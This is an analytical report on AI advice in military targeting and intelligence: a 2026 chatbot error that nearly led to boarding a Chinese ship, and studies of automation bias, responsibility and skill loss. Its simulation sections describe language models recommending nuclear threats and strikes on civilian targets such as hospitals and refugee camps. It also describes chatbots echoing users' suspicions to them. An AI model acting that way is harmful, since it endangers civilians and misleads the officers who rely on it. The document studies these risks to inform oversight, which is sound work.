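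Developers can test a detection score against results, for example by counting how many trucks with a score of 87 turned out to be launchers. A chatbot will also give a percentage if asked, but that number means little unless someone has checked its percentages against the right answers to many similar questions.

This problem is worse when the danger is rare, as it was with Patriot's missile warnings. Suppose one ship in 10,001 is carrying nuclear parts, and a chatbot correctly flags it but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Ten of the 11 ships it flags are then carrying no nuclear parts.

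### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report said the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, but a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. Their account relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to their questions.

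The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The simplest check at this point was to read the manifest and ask a specialist in nuclear equipment what the goods were for. It is unclear how easily a specialist would have spotted the mistake, because CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

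The chatbot then combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached its false conclusion. The analyst could have caught the error by tracing each claim back to the original intercept or web page. This check is more important when secret and public sources are mixed, because a secret intercept can make an unreliable web page beside it seem more credible. The chatbot may also produce a false connection between two genuine sources.

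The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A second analyst could have compared the draft with the original sources before it went out. Readers would also have known what to question if the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo.

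Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, found the story believable. She told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and much harder to see the sources.

The report circulated within the military, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They could have asked another agency to confirm the cargo using its own evidence before sending anyone.

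Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN, which had two sources who said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only at that point, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

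It isn't publicly known what made them look. If every boarding requires such a review, the military's safeguards worked, though very late. If one officer happened to have a doubt, the outcome depended on who was on duty, as it may have with Petrov. A boarding takes hours to arrange, which gave officials time that the staff who approved the Minab strike may not have had. The boarding party would have found the real cargo, but only after American forces had boarded a Chinese ship.

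One source said the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive expected a serious diplomatic incident and thought a wider conflict was possible only in the wrong circumstances. Nobody can know how China would have responded, but the risk was large compared with the few minutes needed to open the original documents.

Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though the published accounts don't show how much checking he or she did. The term fits the commanders poorly, because they apparently didn't know that AI was involved and trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Training them to be wary of machines would have made no difference unless the report had included a note that AI contributed to it.

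American intelligence has made a similar mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States insisted that the Chinese ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. A chatbot lets one analyst turn a false lead into a finished report with very little work, perhaps before anyone else has seen the evidence.

### Reports in five hours

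CNN's sources said similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports their warning that pressure to work faster could lead more analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking. It also reports that the chatbot in the ship case remains unidentified and could have been a commercial or government product. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, and they have no single standard for verifying AI output.

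Most staff work has lower stakes than a boarding, but there is a lot of it. The Pentagon has offered chatbots to all its services since December 2025. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described loading papers into an AI tool to draft a report to Congress in five hours, which would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) says it is unclear how the Pentagon checks such reports for accuracy. It compares them with a report that the consulting firm KPMG withdrew after a research group found false claims in its case studies.

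Much of the 200 hours presumably went on reading the papers. That reading shows staff which papers are weak and prepares them to answer follow-up questions. Staff who read only the draft may know little more than Congress does. If they also checked every claim carefully and this took 60 hours, the report would still take only 65 hours, about a third of the original time. Whether they do the check depends on whether their superiors now expect the report in five hours.

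### What language models recommend in simulated wars

The chatbot in the ship case got a fact wrong. Officers may also ask a chatbot what to do, and researchers have tested this by putting language models in charge of simulated crises.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It came from CSIS and Scale AI, which also sells planning software to the Pentagon. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed country and chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, then asked every question five times with the options in a different order each time.

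The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation (58%).

The models' answers were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so five officers who asked one model the same thing could have received different recommendations on the other 57%. An officer who asked only once would see a single confident answer. Asking several times is an easy way to expose an unstable recommendation, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

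Details that an officer might not expect to matter also changed the advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The test can't show whether that reflects real strategic differences or a stereotype. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

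*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models would choose unlawful targets. In each of 90 simulated conflicts, one model controlled six imaginary governments for 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose up to three actions for each government from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, strikes on military targets and strikes on purely civilian ones, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilian targets.

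| Model | Conflicts with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 (Meta)** | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| **GPT-4o (OpenAI)** | About one-third | 1.50 |
| **Gemini 2.5 (Google)** | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

Civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of Llama's actions, assuming that every government took three actions on every turn, or 252 per conflict. Across the three models, the expected civilian toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, rose from about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have missed the increase.

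Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, because half of them were strikes. The study also had no human group, so its results show that the models differ from one another but not whether they are worse than officers. The unlawful choices were easy to recognise. An officer can see what is wrong with a recommendation to bomb a refugee camp, but nothing about the report on the Chinese ship looked wrong.

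In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. No model gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing, though some reduced the level of violence. When games had a deadline, the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 75%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 100% to 33%. A staff that tested a model on problems without time limits could therefore misjudge the advice it would give in a real crisis, which usually has a deadline.

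*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. It says that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation. Payne describes another experiment, set in a crisis between the United States and China, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. That comparison is more useful than a count of threats, because experts sometimes recommend threats too.

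Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The models an armed force uses may also have had extra training for military work.

### What happens to the person who reads the answer

No officer or analyst received the advice in the tests by Jensen and colleagues, by Drinkall, or by Payne. The results therefore can't show how often a person would follow an escalatory recommendation, or whether reading it would make a milder option look weak. Drinkall called for research on how models' suggestions affect people, but there still seem to be few experiments on how chatbot advice changes the decisions of serving officers or analysts.

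The closest evidence comes from people outside intelligence and staff work. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school, which found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". If that description is accurate, better warnings about errors would not be enough, because these users relied on answers they already knew were wrong.

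The article also reports a Princeton study of chatbots that tend to agree with their users. Talking to a popular chatbot affected people in much the same way as receiving evidence for what they already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". An analyst who suspects a ship and asks whether its cargo could be nuclear may therefore get the same suspicion back, better written. The published accounts don't give the wording of the question about the Chinese ship, so it is unclear whether this happened in that case.

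Analysts may be harder for a chatbot to mislead than ordinary users because questioning sources is part of their job, but they may also be more susceptible because they work under deadlines and often never learn whether they were right. Researchers could give analysts the same file on a ship and randomly assign them to work alone, with a chatbot that states a conclusion, or with one that lists the evidence on both sides and links to it. They would then compare how often each group was right and how sure its members were when they were wrong.

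### Using a chatbot to challenge an assumption

A chatbot can argue against a suspicion as well as strengthen it. The analyst in the ship case could have asked it which harmless goods matched the description of the cargo, and what evidence would rule out a nuclear use. On the Vincennes, only one officer suggested that the supposed F-14 might be a commercial aircraft, perhaps because others were reluctant to contradict their colleagues during a fight. An officer can ask a chatbot for the case against a plan without offending anyone, and nobody has to risk their career to make that case.

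Language models can also search far more material than a person can read. Drinkall reports that supporters expect them to let decision-makers consider more information with less mental effort. An analyst could use them to look for contrary evidence, for example by asking for every document that gives another explanation for a shipment.

Payne argues that simulations with language models can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers first calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. In Payne's games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the other side comply. Such a result could prompt a planner to re-examine a strategy that depends on an enemy backing down. But if models are more aggressive than human experts, a simulated enemy may retaliate where a real one would not, and the planner could reject a sound plan.

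A chatbot's objections can be as false as its conclusions, so someone has to check them too. Asking it to review its own answer may not help much if it makes the same mistake twice. Having the chatbot find documents for an analyst to read is safer than having it decide what they mean. The analyst loses a few minutes if it finds an irrelevant document, but if it misses the one document that explains the cargo, the analyst may take the empty search as proof that no innocent explanation exists.

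## How AI advice affects responsibility, moral strain and skill

A human probably approved the strike on the school in Minab, but the Pentagon has not made public whom it holds responsible. It could blame the officer who approved the target, the commanders who ordered such a large assault with so little notice, the officials who cut the staff working to prevent civilian harm, or the company that built Maven. An error rate doesn't show who should answer for the deaths, how approving such a strike affects an officer afterwards, or whether people who have relied on software for years could still do the analysis themselves.

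### What a reasonable commander would decide

Under the law of war, the test of a commander's decision is what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, judging in good faith from the information known at the time (Dorsey 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). A commander therefore does not break the rule of proportionality just because a strike kills more civilians than expected.

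Advice that nobody can check makes this test harder to apply. Suppose software estimates that a strike on an ammunition store will kill four civilians. The commander thinks destroying the store justifies that harm and approves the strike, but 20 people die because the software counted residents and missed a street market. If a staff officer had made the estimate, the commander could have asked where the number came from and might have learned that nobody had counted the shoppers. If the software can't show how it reached its estimate, the commander can't check it this way.

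Whether the approval was reasonable then depends largely on what the commander knew about the software. A commander who had seen it perform well in tests on crowded streets had grounds to rely on it, but one who had never seen test results had much weaker grounds and could have asked for drone footage of the street.

The test could also weaken over time. It measures a commander against other competent commanders, so if nearly all of them come to accept such estimates without checking them, that may start to look reasonable. An officer who errs by overruling the software might then have more to explain than one who errs by following it.

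Armed forces estimated the number of civilians a strike would kill before they had this software. Some use a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a superior. If the cut-off is ten and the estimate is nine, the officer can approve the strike, but nine deaths may still be far too many for a minor target. Dorsey worries that officers will assume a strike is lawful because the estimate is below the cut-off, and that AI will entrench this habit by producing more estimates, faster.

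An estimate can also influence a commander who revises it. People tend to adjust too little from the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If the software's estimate is four and new video shows a crowd, a commander might raise it to eight, whereas someone who had seen only the video would have said 20. Dorsey presents this as a risk and does not report testing it on commanders.

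### Who takes the blame

The person closest to an automated machine often takes the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the operator protects the machine's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the tank they used as a guide stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but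 kept the reactor running.

Official rules can make this outcome more likely. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 had not malfunctioned when it shut off, so the crew were the only part of the system that could have failed.

Palantir reasoned similarly when it denied responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike. If Maven worked as Palantir intended, and a commander decides on every strike, the commander is the obvious person to blame. *Who is controlling whom?*, an article about AI in security work, warns that people who still make the final decision risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for the machine's mistakes.

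Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Newspapers first reported the accidents nearly two years after they began, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks crumple zones form most easily right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. She is describing how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and makes no claim about how courts decide.

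Military cases also give mixed support for Elish's pattern. The Patriot officer who faced a reprimand for acting as trained fits it well, but the captain of the Vincennes received a medal, and some early reports on Minab blamed an AI model.

Senior leaders may be tempted to blame the machine. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that confidence scores and layers of procedure can serve as "moral insulation", so that leaders experience a killing as authorised by the process rather than as their own act. This can happen alongside the problem Elish describes. A general can point to a thoroughly tested system while the captain who clicked "approve" answers for the result.

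Existing law offers a way to hold that general responsible. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I set out command responsibility, the duty of commanders to prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. Commanders can be responsible if they had information that should have warned them of a violation and did not take feasible steps to stop it. They are also responsible for their own orders. If a general knows that a system is wrong about one target in ten and orders reviews of 20 seconds each, the general has largely decided how many errors the reviewers will catch. Because the law already covers the officers who designed and ordered the procedure, the reviewer need not take all the blame.

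American policy supports this reply. The US Defense Department's first AI principle, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, is that people "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of the department's systems.

The weakness in the reply is that a superior can be responsible for a subordinate's violation only if there was one, and an honest mistake is usually not a war crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes this problem for autonomous weapons, where an accident falls outside the definitions of war crimes if nobody intended the harm or knew about it. The article responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares such accidents with human targeting mistakes, and it disputes that gaps in accountability are inevitable.

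The gap should be smaller for AI advice, because a person approved the strike and investigators can ask what that person knew. But if the reviewer, the general and the programmer all acted in good faith, a court might convict nobody even though their combined work destroyed a school.

Command responsibility is also hard to apply to the work of private engineers, because they are not a commander's subordinates. Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, conclude that the doctrine appears robust in theory and raises serious concerns in practice, but that these concerns do not rule out using it. The doctrine works best against officers who set review times and error thresholds, because their orders leave a record. It does little to stop the public from blaming whoever gave the final approval.

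### How responsible users feel

Users who feel less responsible for a decision may make it less carefully, even though they are just as responsible in law. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI advice affects this sense of responsibility. In the study, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies.

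Some scenarios, such as those with enemies and no civilians nearby, had a clear answer. In the morally difficult ones, an attack could kill enemies but harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. In some blocks, an AI recommended an action after they read the scenario and before they decided. After deciding, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

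| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| **Without AI advice** | 75.22 |
| **With AI advice** | 69.11 |
| **15 seconds to decide** | 73.26 |
| **4 seconds to decide** | 70.82 |
| **Morally difficult scenario, 15 seconds** | 73.82 |
| **Morally difficult scenario, 4 seconds** | 70.28 |

The drop in felt responsibility with AI advice is statistically significant but small, about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt strongly responsible. They attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of the difficult cases and 2% of the cases where it was clearly wrong. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of AI advice or time pressure on these rates, so the lower ratings did not appear to lead to more attacks.

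The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. People might feel slightly less responsible after advice from a colleague too, with some justification, because the colleague contributed to the decision.

Being given an order has a much larger effect. In *Only giving orders?*, an experiment in which pressing a key could give another person an electric shock, participants rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they received orders. That is a drop of 48 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 3 when the Belgian result is converted to the same scale. The experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but the contrast matters for targeting cells because an officer whose superiors expect them to agree with the software may feel more like someone obeying an order than someone taking advice.

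Soldiers may also react to orders differently from civilians. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they feel in control, so researchers use these judgements to measure the sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found that the gap in sense of agency between choosing freely and obeying orders was not the same for junior cadets as for civilian students. The 41% may therefore not apply to officers.

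*Split-Second Decisions* reports a related experiment with cadets and officers, in which some of the AI's advice was obviously wrong. AI advice made participants more likely to choose wrong and morally questionable actions, and time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants felt less responsible when working with the AI, but seemed to regain some sense of responsibility when it made a mistake. That recovery is reassuring only for mistakes that users notice. At Minab the old database entry looked normal, so an officer would have had no cue to feel more responsible.

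Some people may rely on AI because it lets them feel less responsible. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues call this moral buffering. Someone who defers to the software can share any guilt with the people who chose to deploy it. Tontrup and Sprigman found a possible civilian example in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, which gave people $10 to divide with someone else. Those who involved an AI gave less away, and people who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it. But dividing $10 is very different from approving a strike, and people who already wanted to keep the money may have been more likely to choose the AI.

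### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting psychological harm that can follow when people do, allow or witness something that violates their moral beliefs. If AI advice reduces guilt, it might protect users from this harm. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues accept that possibility, but warn that people may then prefer to share responsibility even when this is bad for the mission. Commanders may therefore have to choose between protecting officers from moral injury and having them check advice carefully.

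Drone crews are the closest comparison. They usually work far from danger, but US Air Force surveys have found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in some of them, at lower rates than among troops returning from combat. One likely reason for the symptoms is that crews watch people closely, often for hours, as they did before the Kabul strike of 2021.

The experience of drone crews suggests that distance from the battlefield does not fully protect people from distress when they take part in a killing, and this is probably also true of people who approve AI recommendations. But the rates of harm among drone crews can't be applied to this group, because drone crews work long, irregular shifts, which also cause distress, and often see the people they kill. An officer who approves names from a list may see only a score and never learn what happened.

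That officer may also approve far more strikes than a drone crew carries out. Someone who approves 500 recommendations from a system that is wrong one time in ten can work out that about 50 were probably mistakes, but not which ones. A drone operator is more likely to remember a particular person. There seems to be no published study of moral injury among people who approve AI-recommended targets, so nobody knows which experience is harder to live with.

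Distress may also come long after the decision. Most of the Australian cadets who had to tell a camera from a rifle felt sure their choice was right even when it was wrong, and they were more confident when the footage was blurred. An equally confident gunner in a real war might learn only from a later investigation that the dead man had been holding a camera.

Commanders can have doubts even after a successful strike. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's AI system has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for six months, unable to say which country's standard applied because Australia had not published one for such a case. The account is written as a story and is not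 evidence of how often this happens, though its author writes "as someone who has been in the room". If it is realistic, some of the strain comes from having to approve a killing without clear rules, and more accurate software would not relieve that strain.

### Losing the skill to check

An analyst learns to recognise a launcher by looking at many vehicles, most of which turn out to be something else. Suppose an analyst used to examine 1,000 vehicles a week. Software now does the first search and marks 50 as launchers, 48 of them correctly. The analyst gets practice on 50 vehicles instead of 1,000 and sees only two false alarms a week. If nobody reports which two were wrong, the analyst learns nothing from them. A more accurate system would give the analyst even less practice at catching errors.

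Experienced analysts may keep their skills for years, but new analysts may never acquire them, because their predecessors learned by doing the routine searches that the software now does.

Much of the evidence for this comes from aviation. According to research that Elish reviews, skills decline when automation takes over a task, and pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases. Free time also does not necessarily lead to better thinking, which is a problem for supporters who expect commanders to spend the time AI saves on harder questions.

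On Flight 447, the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but one of them kept raising it. Lack of practice may explain this, but the design also misled the crew. When the nose was much too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. We can't tell from the crash how much of the confusion came from lost skill. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, so some loss of skill can be acceptable.

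Medicine provides a more direct comparison of people's work before and after they got used to AI. After four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it than they had before its introduction. Other changes over the same months may have contributed.

Targeting differs from aviation and medicine in ways that could make skill loss worse. Pilots can practise emergencies in a simulator, and a doctor who removes a growth gets a laboratory result. An analyst who wrongly confirms that an object is a launcher may never learn of the mistake, especially if the strike destroys the evidence.

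Direct military evidence of skill loss is scarce. The US Army's staffing and training decisions after 1991 left Patriot crews less skilled, but that does not show that experienced operators forgot what they knew. The three-month study by Tossell and colleagues was long enough for some change to appear, but it did not measure how well the cadets could validate targets alone.

### Losing moral judgement

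Ethical decision-making may weaken in the same way, because it also depends on practice. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe it as noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, reaching a judgement and acting on it. In the example of the disused community centre, an officer must first think to ask whether people go there for food. If software always chooses which facts to show, the officer gets little practice at asking what is missing. Dorsey warns that commanders who repeatedly follow AI recommendations may become worse at judging proportionality for themselves.

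No experiment with soldiers seems to have tested this over time. Tossell and colleagues did find that later advice does not always cancel the effect of earlier advice. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians, 16 returned to their original choice after hearing the opposite recommendation and 14 did not. Changing position after hearing a good argument may be a sign of good judgement, and in their explanations cadets mentioned outcomes, duties to protect people and their own values, as well as trust in the adviser.

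Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that people with good character and well-trained judgement can use software responsibly even if they don't fully understand it. A system might correctly identify enemy fighters whom it is legal to attack, but miss a moral reason to spare them that an experienced officer would see. They also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource.

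That suggestion is compatible with the worry about lost practice if armed forces are careful about what they delegate. The two seem to conflict because commanders should use their judgement often if it weakens without practice, but save it for the decisions that need it most if using it tires them. A commander loses little moral practice by letting software sort 1,000 target files by the age of their images, and may have more energy left for difficult cases. But deciding whether nine civilian deaths are excessive for a particular target is the kind of judgement commanders need to practise, and they get no practice at it if they leave it to a cut-off value.

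## Whether AI users need different treatment from users of other equipment

If AI advice can weaken its users' judgement, armed forces may have reason to train, test and protect those users differently from people who use a rifle or a radio. That depends partly on how AI advice differs from other equipment and partly on whether any special measure works well enough to justify the resources it needs.

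### The case for a separate category

Soldiers use a rifle or a radio to carry out a decision that somebody has already made. If the rifle jams, the soldier still knows what the target was. AI advice helps to form the decision itself. If the software mislabels a tanker truck as a launcher, an analyst may believe the label and never consider that the truck could be anything else.

An AI's errors are also harder to notice than a jammed rifle, because a wrong label looks just like a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced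 radiologists it fell from 82% to 46%, although they were doing their normal work and had the image in front of them. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer more as an output gets harder to check. That is a risk for officers who see only a name and a score.

A rifle shoots much the same way from one month to the next, but software can behave differently after an update or in a country whose vehicles and buildings differ from those in its training data. An operator's sense of when to trust it may then be wrong. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. By the time a review is finished, it may describe software that the unit no longer uses. CSET therefore recommends certifying units repeatedly, and wants commanders to specify when, where and in what context staff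 may use a system.

Tests of AI software alone can't show whether people using it will be more or less accurate than it is. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they made the right choice about whether to follow it only 64% of the time. They would have done better by always following it. But in 50 military cyber intelligence exercises, in which one team attacked and another defended, analysts working with AI had an average detection rate of 71%, compared with 46% for analysts alone and 39% for AI alone.

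These differences build on one another. If users can't see an error, their main protection is knowing when the system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. A flaw in Maven could also affect over 100,000 users at once, rather than the single desk affected by one analyst's bad habit.

### The case against

Opponents of a separate category can reply that AI should be compared with radar, maps and human intelligence officers rather than with a rifle. These also shape judgement, and their errors can be just as hard to see. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners picked out the wrong building and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. The captain of the Vincennes got false information about the airliner from his own crew. A colleague's reliability can also change without notice, for example through tiredness.

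Kahn describes military AI as the latest in a long line of aids. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release a bomb, and later guidance kits needed only coordinates. Armed forces already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground or an aircraft crashes, Kahn writes, and he expects them to write similar rules for accidents with autonomous systems. The legal duty to verify a target applies whether the information came from software or a scout.

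Some professionals already check AI more sceptically than they check colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed opinions from either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. Their final decisions were still less accurate when the AI gave the first opinion, probably because it raised more false alarms than the human readers.

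The choice of participants may also have made automation bias look worse than it is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four studies without evidence of the bias used experts on realistic tasks. The three other studies that used experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

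*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. But each group made only 30 such readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram test did much worse. Experience seems to reduce the danger, but a commander can't assume that experience removes it.

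Special treatment also has drawbacks in combat. An extra five-minute check on each of 1,000 targets takes 83 staff-hours, or about seven 12-hour shifts. Kahn warns that requiring human control can cause accidents by adding to the load on people under stress. If soldiers already distrust AI, as the Israeli personnel described on Schneier on Security did, more warnings could lead them to reject advice that would have saved lives.

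These objections are strong against a category that covers everyone who uses AI. A soldier who schedules lorry repairs with AI doesn't need the same safeguards as an officer who approves strikes, while a Patriot operator may need them even if the system contains no AI. A better category would cover people whose decisions can kill and who depend on output that they can't easily check in the time available. The objections are weakest against the argument about updates. Maps and colleagues also change, but a developer can change every user's advice overnight, so the case for retesting users after a major update is clearer than the case for most other special rules.

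### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Someone who sees the software's answer first may anchor on it. In Catalonia, a tool called RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and prison officials then confirm or change the estimate. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the timing of AI advice affects people's accuracy. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish adults read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Half saw an AI's estimate before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Across two such experiments, wrong estimates reduced accuracy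 more when people saw them before judging for themselves. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI summaries of customer reviews, which often didn't change readers' opinions if they had read the reviews first.

The order may also partly explain the West Point cadets' low automation bias in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues.

The drawback is that people who have committed to an answer also resist good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, people switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

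Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides. They tested this by combining answers that people had already given without AI. The method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. If that person spent 45 minutes on each disputed target, 1,000 targets would require about 165 to 370 extra staff-hours.

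The gain came only from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If the same rates applied to 1,000 recommendations to strike, of which 770 were sound, separate judgements would lead to about 80 more strikes on valid targets and 27 more wrongful strikes. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is more than three times as bad as a missed target should therefore reject the method, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall. Holding fire whenever the person and the AI disagree would avoid many of those wrongful strikes, but more valid targets would escape.

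If only the software has found a target, a reviewer can't propose it independently. But the screen could show the images and location while hiding the label and score until the reviewer has written down what the object is. This takes longer than checking a finished answer, so a force might do it only for targets that can't move.

### Warnings about errors

A warning is the simplest measure, and one set of experiments suggests that its wording matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled each image and was consistently wrong about one type, which made up a sixth of the images. Some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. After 60 images,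 the students classified 25 more without the AI.

| What students read | Errors on the type the AI got wrong, with AI | Errors on the same type after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| **"20% wrong"** | 13% | 7% |
| **"80% correct"** | 20% | 13% |
| **Nothing about accuracy** | 29% | 19% |

The warning did not noticeably increase errors on images where the AI was right. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The clear difference was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the AI-assisted images. A second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. On images where the AI was wrong, people who had read this warning made errors 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for the others.

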